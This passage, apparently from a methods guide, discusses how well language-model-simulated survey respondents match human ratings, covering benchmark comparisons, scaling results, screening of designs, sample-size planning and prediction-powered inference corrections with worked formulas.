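The overall score was also a poor guide to whether the answers were useful for prediction. A regression fitted on some of the employees explained 28% of the variation in other employees' performance ratings. Fitted on simulated answers instead, it predicted real employees' ratings worse, on average, than giving everyone the mean rating would have. Answers from four language models produced regressions that matched the human-trained one, but MiniMax M3 was not among those models. A team should test the property its decision depends on rather than rely on a general score.

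Changing a profile from manager to non-manager, or the reverse, shifted the simulated answers by 0.49 standard deviations on average, close to the real difference of 0.46. Simulated respondents therefore don't always exaggerate differences between groups, the error that made simulated customers a poor guide to which group to target.

The researchers' advice depends on the use:

- For a pilot study that only needs the direction of an effect, they consider simulated answers good enough if the prompt includes a full profile.
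- For calculating how many people a study needs, they recommend a statistical baseline, because it reproduces the spread and correlations better.
- For checking a model for bias, they recommend measuring the gap between its answers and people's.
- For replacing a human sample, they do not recommend simulated answers.

Simulated answers can suggest the direction of a real effect, but they can't show that it exists. In 36 of the 37 models, the main indirect effect had the right direction, but the models also produced effects that people did not show. The advice about sample size helps only a team that already has some human answers to fit the baseline on.

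### Which tasks simulations do better on

Researchers have made similar comparisons for other tasks, though not always with a ceiling or a baseline. The table includes a rough estimate of what a rule that uses no information about people would score, calculated from each study's numbers or formulas.

| Task | Human data | Result for the simulations | Result without any knowledge of people |
|---|---|---|---|
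| Choosing a preferred design | 29 studies, 2,073 people, 78 tasks | Same favourite in 53% of tasks | About 40%, by guessing |
| Choosing where to click first | 12 studies, 3,431 people, 45 tasks | Same top choice in 71% of tasks | About 11%, by guessing |
| Deciding whether to buy a product | 40 people, 80 shopping sessions | 0.9 out of 1 | 1, by always predicting a purchase |
| Responding to security and privacy scenarios | 11 tests | Average of 56 out of 100 | 50, by showing no effect |
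| Reproducing classic experiments | 12 studies | At most 0.50 out of 1 | 0.50, with evidence that favours neither conclusion |

The design preferences come from *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026). Organisations had used the researchers' platform, UXtweak, to ask people which of several designs they preferred. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 a description of the whole audience and had it return 20 people's choices at a time. The simulated choices covered about 2.6 designs per task on average, so a random guess would have matched people's favourite roughly 40% of the time. With only 78 tasks, the model's 53% match rate is weak evidence that it did better than guessing.

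Simulating one person at a time made the results worse, because nearly all the simulated people chose the same design. The simulated choices differed significantly from real people's in 91% of tasks, up from 44%. Removing the details from the audience description made almost no difference.

In the same researchers' first-click tests, people clicked on an average of nine different areas per task, so 71% agreement is far above the roughly 11% expected from guessing. But GPT-4.1 had an easier task, because it chose from a list of labelled areas while people had to find them on the page. A program that only looked for a label containing words from the task might also have done well, but Kuric and colleagues did not test one. In the tasks whose wording gave away the label, people also mostly clicked on the same area.

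Some of these studies also asked for ratings, such as how intuitive a page was. The most common simulated rating was the highest or second-highest point of the scale on every question, while people nearly agreed on some questions and split evenly on others. Across all the multiple-choice and rating questions, the model's most common answer matched people's only half the time. A simulation that predicts where people will click may therefore not predict how they will rate the page.

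In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then acted as each person's digital twin and did the same tasks. The twins' decisions on whether to buy scored 0.9 on F1, a measure that is 1 for perfect predictions. Every person bought something, so a rule that always predicted a purchase would have scored 1.

The twins chose the same product as the person they simulated in only 1.3% of cases. This figure is hard to judge because Sun and colleagues did not ask anyone to shop twice, so we don't know how often people would repeat their own choices. People also seldom chose the same product as one another.

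Most ratings of the assistant did not differ significantly between people and twins, but the study could easily have missed differences that matter. If all the ratings varied as much as those for satisfaction with the product, a study of 40 people would miss a true difference of a third of a point about half the time. The twins' satisfaction ratings were significantly lower than people's (3.97 against 4.5 out of 5), which is another exception to rating inflation. Real customers also reported frustrations, such as Rufus getting a customer's gender wrong, that the twins rarely mentioned in their written comments.

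In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built 30 tests from 15 published studies and ran them with 12 models. Each model averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100 across all the tests. In the 11 behaviour tests, simulated people decided, for example, whether to reveal personal information on a casual-looking or an official-looking website. A simulation scores 50 if the website's appearance has no effect on the decision. The median score was 51.5, so the simulated effects were often tiny or in the wrong direction.

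Attitude questionnaires averaged higher, at 66, but they are scored with a different formula. Under that formula, a score of 66 corresponds to an average that is off by about 0.7 standard deviations, which is a large error. The gap between 66 and 56 therefore doesn't prove that attitudes are easier to simulate than behaviour.

Personas that described people's attitudes to the exact subject of a questionnaire made the answers less varied. With these personas, 754 of 759 simulated people gave the highest answer when asked about shredding or burning personal documents. When the personas described attitudes to privacy more generally, 461 did, and many mentioned practical obstacles, such as not owning a shredder.

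In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) reran 12 classic experiments on subjects such as biased judgments and games of trust. They used ten models and four kinds of prompt, from no persona to a detailed life story. Their score for agreement on conclusions is:

agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Here p is the probability that an effect exists according to the human data, and q is the probability according to the simulated data. If p is 0.95 and q is 0.90, the agreement is 0.86. If the simulated data give no evidence either way, q is 0.5 and the agreement is 0.5 whatever the value of p. The best of the 40 combinations of model and prompt scored 0.50, so on average it did no better than data that give no evidence. On a separate score for the size of the effects, where 1 is perfect agreement, the highest result was 0.25.

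Combining models didn't help either. Drawing each answer from a randomly chosen model reduced the agreement on conclusions to about 0.26. In the Lithuanian audit, the average of all the models' answers scored lower than any single model's answers.

Simulations seem to do better when the answer can be inferred from the wording of the task or from common knowledge. For example, a label on a page may repeat a word from the task, or the result may be one that many people have written about, such as managers being more engaged than other staff. Simulations do worse when the result depends on taste or on a small change in the situation. Kuric and colleagues found that the gap between simulated and human responses was wider for complex designs such as dashboards, and for texts that said the same thing in different words.

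This pattern partly fits the idea from Shao and colleagues' chart study that simulations reproduce the results experts can confidently predict. But none of these later studies asked experts to predict the results first, and the classic experiments are evidence against the idea. The simulations usually failed to reproduce those experiments' results, although the results are in textbooks and a psychologist could predict most of them. The simulations may have failed partly because most of the models were small or cheap.

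Another likely reason is that many of these experiments show people making mistakes. A model may have learned that people make a certain mistake and still give the correct answer when it plays a participant, as the simulated crowds did with the melting point of aluminium. Liu and colleagues found that telling models to act as a human participant made agreement worse for some of them, and they suspect that the instruction makes the models too rational. Before trusting a simulation on a predictable result, a team should also check whether people usually give the sensible answer.

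### Whether larger and newer models do better

The best evidence that larger models do better comes from Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*. They tested 85 models that differed mainly in the amount of computation used in training, on three tasks: opinions in the World Values Survey, choices in psychology experiments, and changes in Americans' lives over several decades. They measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to what people actually answered or did. Loss fell steadily as training computation grew:

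log(loss) ≈ a + b × log(computation), where b is negative

This relationship explained 85% to 97% of the variation in loss, depending on the task. The researchers then tested 35 larger open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, to estimate how much more improvement to expect.

The expected gains from more capable models vary by country. Models' general ability, measured by standard benchmarks, explained 60% of the differences in how well they predicted Canadian opinion, but only 6% for Pakistan and 8% for Myanmar. The link tended to be stronger for places whose cities appeared more often in a sample of training text. Ziems and colleagues estimated that about 83 times as much computation could bring the error for Myanmar close to zero. That is probably too optimistic, because it assumes the error keeps falling in a straight line, and progress would normally slow before the error got that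 low.

In at least a third of the psychology experiments, the researchers don't expect larger models alone to make predictions more accurate. These include experiments on risky choices and on how people apply what they learned in one task to a related one. The researchers trained models of different sizes on human choices and retested them on the five tasks where predictions had improved least with size. On four of the five, the largest models still didn't clearly beat the smallest. Predictions of how people's lives change also improved slowly. The best model was right 65% of the time, and gaining another five percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much computation.

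All of these were base models, while most people who simulate ratings use chat models. The further training that turns a base model into a chat model tends to make its answers less varied, which may cancel out some of the benefit of size. Ziems and colleagues say their results can't be used to predict how well the most advanced reasoning models will do.

Chat models did not consistently score higher when they were larger, newer or used more reasoning. In the security and privacy tests, GPT-4.1 scored 50 and the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini scored 61. GPT-5 scored 59 with more reasoning and 60 with minimal reasoning. In the Lithuanian audit, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.74, below the older Opus 4.7 at 0.79, and GPT-5.5 was near the bottom at 0.61. More reasoning raised the score for three of the six models tested and lowered it for the other three.

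The design preference tests give the most encouraging results for newer models. GPT-5.2 matched people's favourite in 65% of tasks, compared with 53% for GPT-4.1. The study had only 78 tasks, so the difference could be chance or a real improvement. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė stopped adding models in mid-June 2026, so even their audit doesn't cover the latest ones. A team that switches to a newer model should repeat its check, because the new version may do worse.

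### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge simulated ratings only if they know how the researchers produced and checked them. A report should include:

- The decision or claim that depends on the ratings, the kind of agreement it needs, and the pass mark. The report should say when the researchers set the pass mark and whether they changed it.
- The exact model version, the dates of the runs, the settings, and how often they repeated each prompt. Companies sometimes change a model without changing its name, and some models ignore the temperature setting.
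- The complete prompts, including the personas, the scale, the language, and which objects the model saw together. In the Lithuanian audit, asking the questions in English instead of Lithuanian moved the average answer to an item by 0.26 points, about five times the difference between two identical runs.
- Every model and prompt they tried, including those that did badly, and the data they used to choose among them.
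- Who the human raters were, how the researchers recruited them, how many rated each object, and what the researchers did to detect answers written by AI.
- Which people or objects they held out, and whether the human results were public before the model's training ended.
- The human ceiling and at least one baseline without a language model, next to the model's own score.
- The signed error, the spread of the ratings, and the results for each important group. A single overall score can hide failures in all of these.
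- How often the simulation found a difference where people showed none.
- How many answers were missing, invalid or refused, and how the researchers handled them. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, models refused 4.8% of the time without a persona and 0.3% with a detailed life story.
- The individual human and simulated answers, or the reason for withholding them. Kuric and colleagues, for example, could not publish their data because it belonged to the organisations that had run the tests.
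- Who paid for the work, and whether any of the researchers sell simulated respondents or access to human ones.

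## Screening designs and questions before recruiting people

Before deciding what to test on people, a team can use simulated respondents to find faults in a questionnaire, shorten a list of designs, choose the levels of a stimulus or guess the direction of an effect. Many teams can't afford to check the simulated ratings properly at this stage, because that requires people to rate dozens of objects. The simulated results aren't evidence about people, so in this simulate-then-validate approach the team must still test the model's selections on people.

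### Dry runs of a questionnaire

Branching rules, which determine which question comes next, are the easiest part of a questionnaire to test because every route is either right or wrong. The team lists the possible routes, sends at least one simulated respondent down each, and checks that the intended questions appear. An ordinary script can do this with less computation by trying every combination of answers. A language model is more useful for finding routes that work as programmed but make no sense, such as asking someone who has no car what they pay for parking. The team can also use the simulated answers to test its analysis program before collecting real data.

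The team can look for unclear wording by asking simulated respondents to restate each question before they answer it. If some restatements of "How often do you use charts at work?" include tables in spreadsheets and others don't, the question needs to define "charts". Matching restatements are weaker evidence that a question is clear, since a model may interpret an ambiguous question the same way every time. Models also sometimes misread questions that people would understand. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study* describes how researchers simulating published experiments had to add explanations because the models sometimes struggled with concepts familiar to people.

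The team can estimate how many faults a simulated dry run misses by planting some. If the dry run finds six of ten planted faults, it has probably missed some of the real ones too. A few people should then go through the questionnaire while thinking aloud. After that, the team can open the study to about 30 participants and check for skipped questions, dropouts and implausibly fast answers before recruiting the rest.

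Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, had problems that their simulation could not have revealed. Participants edited summaries of Wikipedia articles to suit an audience, such as children, while a program tried to learn their preferences from the edits. Of the 64 people who finished, the researchers excluded 18 for taking less than five minutes and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged, which left 30.

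The researchers also used the simulation, which ran on GPT-4o, to make the human study smaller. In the simulation, both learning methods beat a version without learning after a single edit and then stopped improving, so the researchers gave people 10 articles instead of 20. They also cut the number of audiences from four to two. With people, only one of the two methods improved significantly between the first and last articles. That result is uncertain because the groups had just 8 to 13 people, and those in the improving group seemed mainly to delete sentences. The shorter study also could not show whether either method would have helped people with more articles. A small human pilot would have been a safer basis for shortening the study.

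### Two large tests of predicted effects

To screen study designs, a model must predict how results differ between conditions, and two large projects have tested whether models can do this. *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 154 published psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced the direction and significance of 76.0% of the main effects but only 47.0% of the interactions, in which the size of one effect depends on another condition. Where the original studies had found no significant effect, GPT-4 produced one 71.6% of the time.

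The final version appeared in *Nature Computational Science* in August 2025, according to Tsinghua University's management school (Tsinghua SEM, 2025). It covered 156 experiments and added Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The three models, which date from March 2023 to December 2024, replicated 73–81% of main effects. They also produced false positives, or significant results where people had shown none, at rates of 68–83%. Some of these may be real effects that the original studies were too small to detect, but that is unlikely to explain such high rates.

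Success rates fell sharply in experiments on sensitive subjects such as race and gender. Even when prompted to ignore social norms, the models tended to give ethically safe answers. Screening messages about such subjects will probably work less well than the overall rates suggest.

The experiments came from leading journals of the past decade, so the models could have seen some of the results in training, and newer models may have seen more. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) used 63 studies from the collection as training data, so success on those studies would not show that its model can predict new ones.

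Hewitt and colleagues ran the other large test and first reported it in 2024. It later appeared in *Nature* as *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, with Ashwini Ashokkumar as lead author. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They then had GPT-4 simulate people's answers in each condition and used the differences between conditions as predictions.

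The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at about 0.85 and were about as accurate as pooled forecasts by people. The correlation remained high for experiments not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorized results can't explain it. But Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, writes in a commentary that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones.

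Hewitt and colleagues also tested the model's predictions against 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many ways of achieving the same goal. These are closer to a team choosing among thirty versions of a chart. The correlations were lower, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

The two projects seem to disagree partly because they used different measures. A correlation doesn't fall when a model doubles every effect, but a model that exaggerates a tiny difference can make it statistically significant and so produce a false finding. Hullman and colleagues put the correlation between simulated and human effects at roughly 0.5 for the experiments that Cui and colleagues repeated. That is well below 0.85, but it suggests that the sizes of the simulated effects contain some information that the significance tests lose.

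### What a pass is worth

Suppose a team has 100 ideas for changing a chart, 10 of which would really affect people's ratings. It simulates all of them and passes every idea with a statistically significant effect. The share of passes that are real is:

share real = (b × s) / [b × s + (1 − b) × f]

Here b is the share of ideas that work, s is the share of working ideas that pass, and f is the share of ideas that don't work but still pass. With the highest rates among the three models, b is 0.10, s is 0.81 and f is 0.83. The table also shows an invented stricter rule and GPT-4's rates from the 2024 preprint. GPT-4's rates are included because the two highest rates may come from different models.

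| Rule | Real effects that pass (of 10) | False effects that pass (of 90) | Share of passes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant, highest rates | 8.1 | 74.7 | 10% |
| Significant, GPT-4 in 2024 | 7.6 | 64.4 | 11% |
| Large simulated effect (invented: 50% of real and 10% of false effects pass) | 5 | 9 | 36% |

If a team chose ideas at random, 10% of them would also have real effects. At these rates, significance in the simulation is almost useless for screening, because ideas that do nothing pass about as often as ideas that work.

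This happens because simulated answers reach statistical significance too easily. Li Ning, who led the Tsinghua team, suggests that people's answers are noisy, while repeated calls to a model essentially query the same respondent. That produces larger differences between conditions and smaller differences within them. Running more simulated respondents makes the problem worse.

The team could require effects to go in the direction the team predicted. If the direction of the false effects were random, about 37 would pass instead of 75, and the share of real effects among those that pass would rise to 18%. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because a model's answers are likely to match many of the team's expectations.

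A better approach is to rank the ideas by simulated effect size and test only the top few. If simulated and human effects both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.85, about six of the simulated top ten would also be in the human top ten. At a correlation of 0.5, the overlap would be about three, compared with one by chance. These figures may be too high for a team comparing similar designs, because the published correlations come from many unrelated experiments, whose effects probably vary more.

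### Choosing which designs people will see

A team that wants to reduce thirty designs to five could proceed as follows:

1. Decide how many designs the budget allows people to rate.
2. Have a few colleagues rank all the designs before anyone runs the simulation.
3. Simulate ratings of each design next to the same reference design, in both orders and with at least two wordings of the prompt.
4. Average the two rankings and choose most of the shortlist from the top. Keep a place for a design that the colleagues liked and the model didn't.
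5. Have people rate the shortlist and a few randomly chosen rejects, and use only their ratings to pick the winner.

The reference design is there because models' ratings from separate sessions can be hard to compare. The colleagues' rankings should help too, because Bickley reports that in the *Nature* study, the model's predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone.

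Screening will still lose some good designs. If the simulated and human average ratings correlate at 0.5, a shortlist of five from thirty designs would leave out people's favourite about half the time. At 0.85, it would do so about one time in ten. But the shortlist may still include a design that people like almost as much. Suppose people's average ratings of the designs centre on 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The best of the thirty would average about 4.1, the best on a shortlist chosen with a correlation of 0.5 about 4.0, and the best of five chosen at random about 3.85. So even a mediocre screen can be worth using when the alternative is to pick five designs at random.

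That calculation assumes the model's mistakes are random. Mistakes do more harm if the model consistently underrates one kind of design. For example, a team that used GPT-4V to screen charts for comparing totals would discard icicle plots every time and might never learn that people like them for that task.

Testing a few rejects helps reveal such a pattern, but it rarely finds a particular good design that the screen rejected. If the best design is among 25 rejects and people rate three picked at random, the chance that they rate the best one is 12%. If any tested reject does as well as the shortlist, the team should test more rejects of the same kind or stop using the screen.

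### Setting levels and guessing directions

To choose stimulus levels, such as the amounts of noise in a scatterplot, a team can simulate ratings across a wide range and see where they start and stop changing. It should then have 20 or 30 people rate five to seven levels, including some outside the range that looked useful in the simulation, and use their ratings to set the final levels. A model can order the levels correctly but put the sharpest change in the wrong place, as GPT-4V did with noise in Shao and colleagues' scatterplots.

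A model can also react far more strongly than people do. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) compared three models with 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. About half of the people saw an AI-generated label on each headline, such as "Unverified". Each model received a description of a participant and the same headline, with the label if that person had seen one.

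In the table, the label's effect is the share of the variation in ratings that the label explained, after setting aside the variation explained by political affiliation. The political gap is how much higher people rated headlines that favoured their own side than those that favoured the other. The last column compares the rating changes in 63 combinations of headline, political group and label.

| Source of ratings | Label's effect | Political gap (points) | Correlation with people's rating changes |
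|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.3% | 0.50 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 0.1% | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 16.8% | 0.00 | 0.72 |

All three models got the direction of the label's overall effect right and were fairly good at predicting which combinations would change most. But Llama's effect was about 56 times as large as people's on this measure, while Gemma's was too small, so a team can't correct simulated effects by halving them all. GPT-5.2 came close to the human results on everything, which is encouraging for newer models, though this was a single experiment and the other two models were small.

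To guess the direction of an effect with a simulation, researchers should first write down their own prediction, then run the simulation with several prompts and with the conditions in both orders. If the direction changes with the prompt, the simulation is not useful for guessing it. If the direction stays the same, they still need a human study to show that the effect exists. That study should use a two-sided test, which can detect an effect in either direction.

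Tsinghua University reports that the models agreed with people on the direction of an effect about 80% of the time, even when they did not fully reproduce a result. This figure also needs a baseline. Researchers often publish effects they predicted, so someone who always predicted that the original hypothesis would hold might do just as well.

Language models predict some effects less reliably than others. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested 11 models on nine laboratory experiments about business decisions. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 failed to reproduce six, while the 72-billion-parameter version reproduced seven. Nearly every model failed at least one, most often an experiment on how waiting time affects what people buy. A team studying reactions to a slow page, for instance, should be especially careful about trusting simulated results.

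### Deciding how many people to recruit

A power calculation estimates how many people a study needs to have a good chance of detecting an effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual significance threshold, the approximate formula is:

people per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation / difference)²

If a simulation exaggerates the difference between two designs and also narrows the spread of ratings, the two errors compound. Suppose the real difference is 0.2 points and people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.

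| Numbers used for planning | Difference | Standard deviation | People per group | Real chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human values | 0.2 | 1.0 | 393 | 80% |
| Simulated difference | 0.4 | 1.0 | 98 | 29% |
| Simulated standard deviation | 0.2 | 0.5 | 98 | 29% |
| Both simulated | 0.4 | 0.5 | 25 | 11% |

With both simulated numbers, the study would probably find nothing, and the team might drop a design that people really preferred.

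Sample sizes planned from simulated effects can be far off. In the headline experiment, the label shifted people's ratings by about 0.11 standard deviations. Detecting that shift would take about 1,300 people per group if each person rated one headline. A researcher using Llama's effect to plan the study would recruit only about 20 per group, while one using GPT-5.2's would recruit about 2,000.

A team can base its sample size on the smallest difference that would change its decision, rather than on a predicted difference. If it would switch to a new chart only for an improvement of at least 0.3 points, it should plan to detect 0.3 points. The standard deviation should come from a pilot or an earlier human study with a similar scale. After a pilot with 30 people, the true standard deviation could still be about 20% lower or 34% higher than the estimate if the ratings are roughly bell-shaped.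 The required sample size grows with the square of the standard deviation, so planning with the higher value would mean recruiting about 80% more people.

If the same people will rate both designs, the calculation also depends on how closely each person's two ratings are related. The pilot should measure this too, by having everyone rate both designs. Simulated respondents are likely to give a poor estimate of it because they reproduce little of how individuals differ.

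## Correcting simulated ratings with a human sample

A team that has recruited human raters can use their ratings to correct the simulated ones, then combine the two. If a few conditions hold, the combined estimate has no bias from the model and is a little more precise than the human ratings alone. In published tests so far, adding a language model's predictions typically improved an estimate about as much as recruiting 1–14% more people would have.

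### How the correction works

The best-known method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. Wei and Zhu point out that, for averages, it follows the logic of a much older tool from survey statistics, the difference estimator. The team needs a sample of people who have given ratings and a much larger file describing people who haven't, such as customer records or census data. The model predicts a rating for everyone in both groups, using the same prompt. Then:

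corrected mean = average prediction for the file + average of (human rating − prediction) in the sample

Suppose 100 people give a product an average rating of 3.4, and the model's predictions for those people average 4.1, which is 0.7 points too high. For the 10,000 other people in the file, the predictions average 4.0, so the corrected mean is 4.0 − 0.7 = 3.3.

The correction removes any error that is the same for every prediction. If every prediction were another 0.5 points higher, the averages would be 4.6 and 4.5, and the corrected mean would still be 4.5 − 1.2 = 3.3.

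Writing the same sum in a different order shows why the answer is 3.3 rather than 3.4:

3.4 + (4.0 − 4.1) = 3.3

The model predicted slightly higher ratings for the 100 people than for everyone else. If its predictions are informative, the sample probably happens to contain a few too many people who like such products, so the correction lowers the human average by 0.1.

The corrected mean stays unbiased even with a bad model, provided the sample and the file are both random samples from the same population. The average prediction then has the same expected value, P, in each. If the true human mean is M, the expected corrected mean is P + (M − P) = M. A bad model can still make the estimate less precise.

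### How much weight to give the predictions

Lowering the human average by the full 0.1 makes sense only if the predictions are good. A later version of the method, called PPI++, therefore gives them a weight, λ (lambda):

corrected mean = human mean + λ × (average prediction for the file − average prediction for the sample)

With λ = 0, the team ignores the model and gets 3.4. With λ = 1 it gets 3.3, and with λ = 0.3 it gets 3.37. The most precise estimate comes from:

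λ = r × (standard deviation of human ratings / standard deviation of predictions)

Here r is the correlation between people's ratings and the model's predictions for them. The team estimates it from the sample, and PPI++ keeps λ between 0 and 1. With n people in the sample and N in the file, the variance of the corrected mean is:

variance = variance of (human rating − λ × prediction) / n + λ² × variance of predictions / N

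Suppose r is 0.3 and the ratings and predictions both have a standard deviation of 1. With λ = 0.3, the first part is 0.91/100 = 0.0091, and the second is 0.09/10,000, about a thousandth of that. Adding a million more simulated respondents would make almost no difference, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 100 people.

With λ = 1, the first part would be 1.4/100, worse than the 1/100 from human ratings alone. The 100 people would then give only about as much precision as 71 people without the predictions. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, by Ye and Yoganarasimhan, shows that this also happens in real data. Across 68 questions answered by both people and their digital twins, giving the predictions full weight made the estimates less precise for 37 and made almost no difference for another 21.

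This method works even if the predictions have an unrealistically narrow spread, as long as they are higher for the people who give higher ratings. If the predictions had a standard deviation of only 0.3, the best λ would be 1 and the corrected mean would be just as precise.

### What a hundred people are worth

With the best λ and a very large file, the precision of the corrected mean equals that of a human-only average from a larger sample. Statisticians call the size of that larger sample the effective sample size:

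effective sample size = n / (1 − R²)

R² is the square of the correlation r. The table shows what the formula gives for 100 people.

| Correlation between predictions and ratings | 100 people are worth | Confidence interval is narrower by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 104 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 110 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 133 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 196 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 526 | 56% |

For the average rating of one product, this correlation is measured across people, between their simulated and actual ratings. A simulated respondent who always answers as an "average user" predicts the same rating for everyone, so it adds no precision to the human sample, even if that rating is exactly right. Digital twins that explain about 4% of the differences between individuals would make a sample of 100 people about as precise as a sample of 104 people without the twins.

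Accuracy is a poor guide to how much a model will help. In one group of questions that Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested, the predictions were 79% accurate, the fourth highest of 14 groups, but the best λ averaged only 0.01. In another group, the predictions were 74% accurate, but the best λ averaged 0.45.

A team can also apply the method to objects instead of people. To estimate the average readability of 10,000 charts, it could have people rate 100 charts picked at random and have a model rate all 10,000. The gain then depends on how well the model's scores correlate with human scores across charts, so a model answering as an average user can help. In the chart tests by Xie and colleagues, GPT-4o's scores correlated with human scores at 0.482. At that level, 100 human-rated charts would give about as precise an estimate as 130 would without the model. The model they trained on human scores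 reached 0.687, which would raise the equivalent to about 189 charts.

When the same people rate two designs, the team can compare the designs by using the difference between each person's two ratings in place of a single rating. The model then has to predict which design each person prefers, which may be harder than predicting who gives high ratings. For experiments that randomly assign people to conditions, *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) presents free software that combines human data with predictions.

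### What can go wrong

The sample and the file must represent the same population. Suppose the predictions are 0.7 points too high for people under 50 and 0.2 too high for older people. If everyone in the sample is under 50 but half of the people in the file are older, the team subtracts 0.7 when the predictions in the file are only 0.45 too high on average. The corrected mean is then 0.25 too low. Wei and Zhu used survey weights to make their samples and file represent the same population, but they warn that the method doesn't fix a survey that certain kinds of people didn't answer.

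The file must also contain the same kinds of information about people as the prompts for the sample. This is a serious limitation because few teams have detailed personas for thousands of people, although a company with good customer records might.

The model must not have learned from the sample's answers. If it has, its errors on those people will be unusually small, and the team will correct too little. Repeatedly adjusting the prompt to fit those answers can cause the same problem. A team that wants to train a model on its human answers therefore has to set some of them aside for the correction.

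Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested different ways of dividing 1,000 people's answers to a diet survey between training and correction. The error in the estimated average was smallest when they used 20% for training and 80% for correction. Using more for training made the estimate more precise by their measure but also increased its bias. In conventional machine learning, researchers can use all the answers for both purposes by splitting the sample into, say, five parts and predicting each part with a program trained on the other four.

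The sample also has to be large enough to estimate the model's errors and choose λ. With 100 people, useless predictions will typically have a correlation of about 0.1 or −0.1 with the ratings by chance. The positive correlation would look like a gain of 1%. Wei and Zhu warn that confidence intervals can be unreliable when the sample is very small.

Correcting the overall average can make the estimate for a particular group worse. Krsteski and colleagues applied one overall correction to predictions for seven groups in the diet survey. The error fell for six groups (for men, from 13.9% to 8.7%) but rose for women, from 4.6% to 7.3%. A team that wants to report results for women should estimate the model's error from the women in its sample.

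### Measured gains

The table expresses each gain as the percentage increase in the number of people that would have improved the estimate by the same amount. All the results except the one for moral dilemmas are for averages. The researchers did not redistribute any of the samples between questions.

| Study | Source of predictions | Human data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broska and colleagues | Language model | 10,000 decisions about moral dilemmas | At most 13% |
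| Krsteski and colleagues | Four small language models | 100 answers to each of three questions | 1–14% |
| *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* | GPT-4o | 68 questions on judgment and decisions | 3.7% |
| Same study | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 133 questions from a political survey | 1.5% |
| Wei and Zhu | Best language model | 46 health outcomes | 2.6% |
| Same study | Best language model | 37 opinions and social indicators | 2.8% |
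| Same study | Conventional machine learning | 46 health outcomes | 10–12% |
| Same study | Conventional machine learning | 37 opinions and social indicators | 7–8% |

The moral dilemmas come from *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025), which treats model predictions as "potentially informative observations" and human answers as the standard. Hullman and colleagues report a gain from 10,000 human decisions to the equivalent of at most 11,275. This gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 by the formula above, adjusted for the size of the file.

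Krsteski and colleagues asked about daily calories, living standards and the Supreme Court. Their largest gain, 14%, came from the diet survey, with personas based on what people had eaten on an earlier day. Their four ways of simulating people gained between 1% and 7% on average across the three questions. When they gave the predictions full weight instead of choosing λ, the 100 people were worth only 57 to 68 people on average.

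The gains also shrank as the human sample grew from 50 to 200. According to the formula, the percentage should stay the same as long as the file is much larger than the sample. The decline may be partly due to small files, since two of the three datasets had fewer than 700 people in total.

In Wei and Zhu's study, the gain differed greatly between questions. With conventional machine learning, it reached 34–36% for self-rated health, physical limitations and vigorous exercise, and 21–23% for home ownership and support for legalising marijuana. The gain was very small for many opinions, because facts such as age and income hardly predict them. Their formula gives predictions full weight, so choosing the weight λ might have increased the language models' gains.

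Wei and Zhu also estimated how answers differed by sex, age, education and race. Most gains were smaller for these differences than for averages. For health outcomes, the best language model's gain was below 1% for each difference. A model that improves the estimate of a product's average rating may therefore barely improve a comparison between customer groups.

Language models have an advantage when nobody has asked a question before, because conventional machine learning needs earlier answers to train on. GPT-5 mini's predictions of self-rated health correlated with people's answers at 0.44. A conventional model reached 0.33 after training on 100 people, 0.46 after 1,000 and 0.49 after 5,000, so GPT-5 mini was about as good as a conventional model trained on a little under 1,000 people. Self-rated health is one of the easiest outcomes to predict, so this comparison may not hold for ratings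 of a new product.

Another possible improvement is to learn about the model's errors from related questions, as Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) do in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* when each question has only a few human answers. They prove that, in large samples, shifting or stretching the predictions gives no improvement beyond choosing λ, so other questions help only if they reveal a curved relationship between the model's ratings and people's. For example, people's average ratings might rise steadily as the model's rating goes from 1 to 4, but be the same for its 4s and 5s. Correcting that curve before applying the formula can narrow the confidence intervals.

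### How many people a model is worth

A team with no human ratings for a new question may still have ratings for similar questions. In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) use such questions to decide how far to trust simulated answers to the new question.

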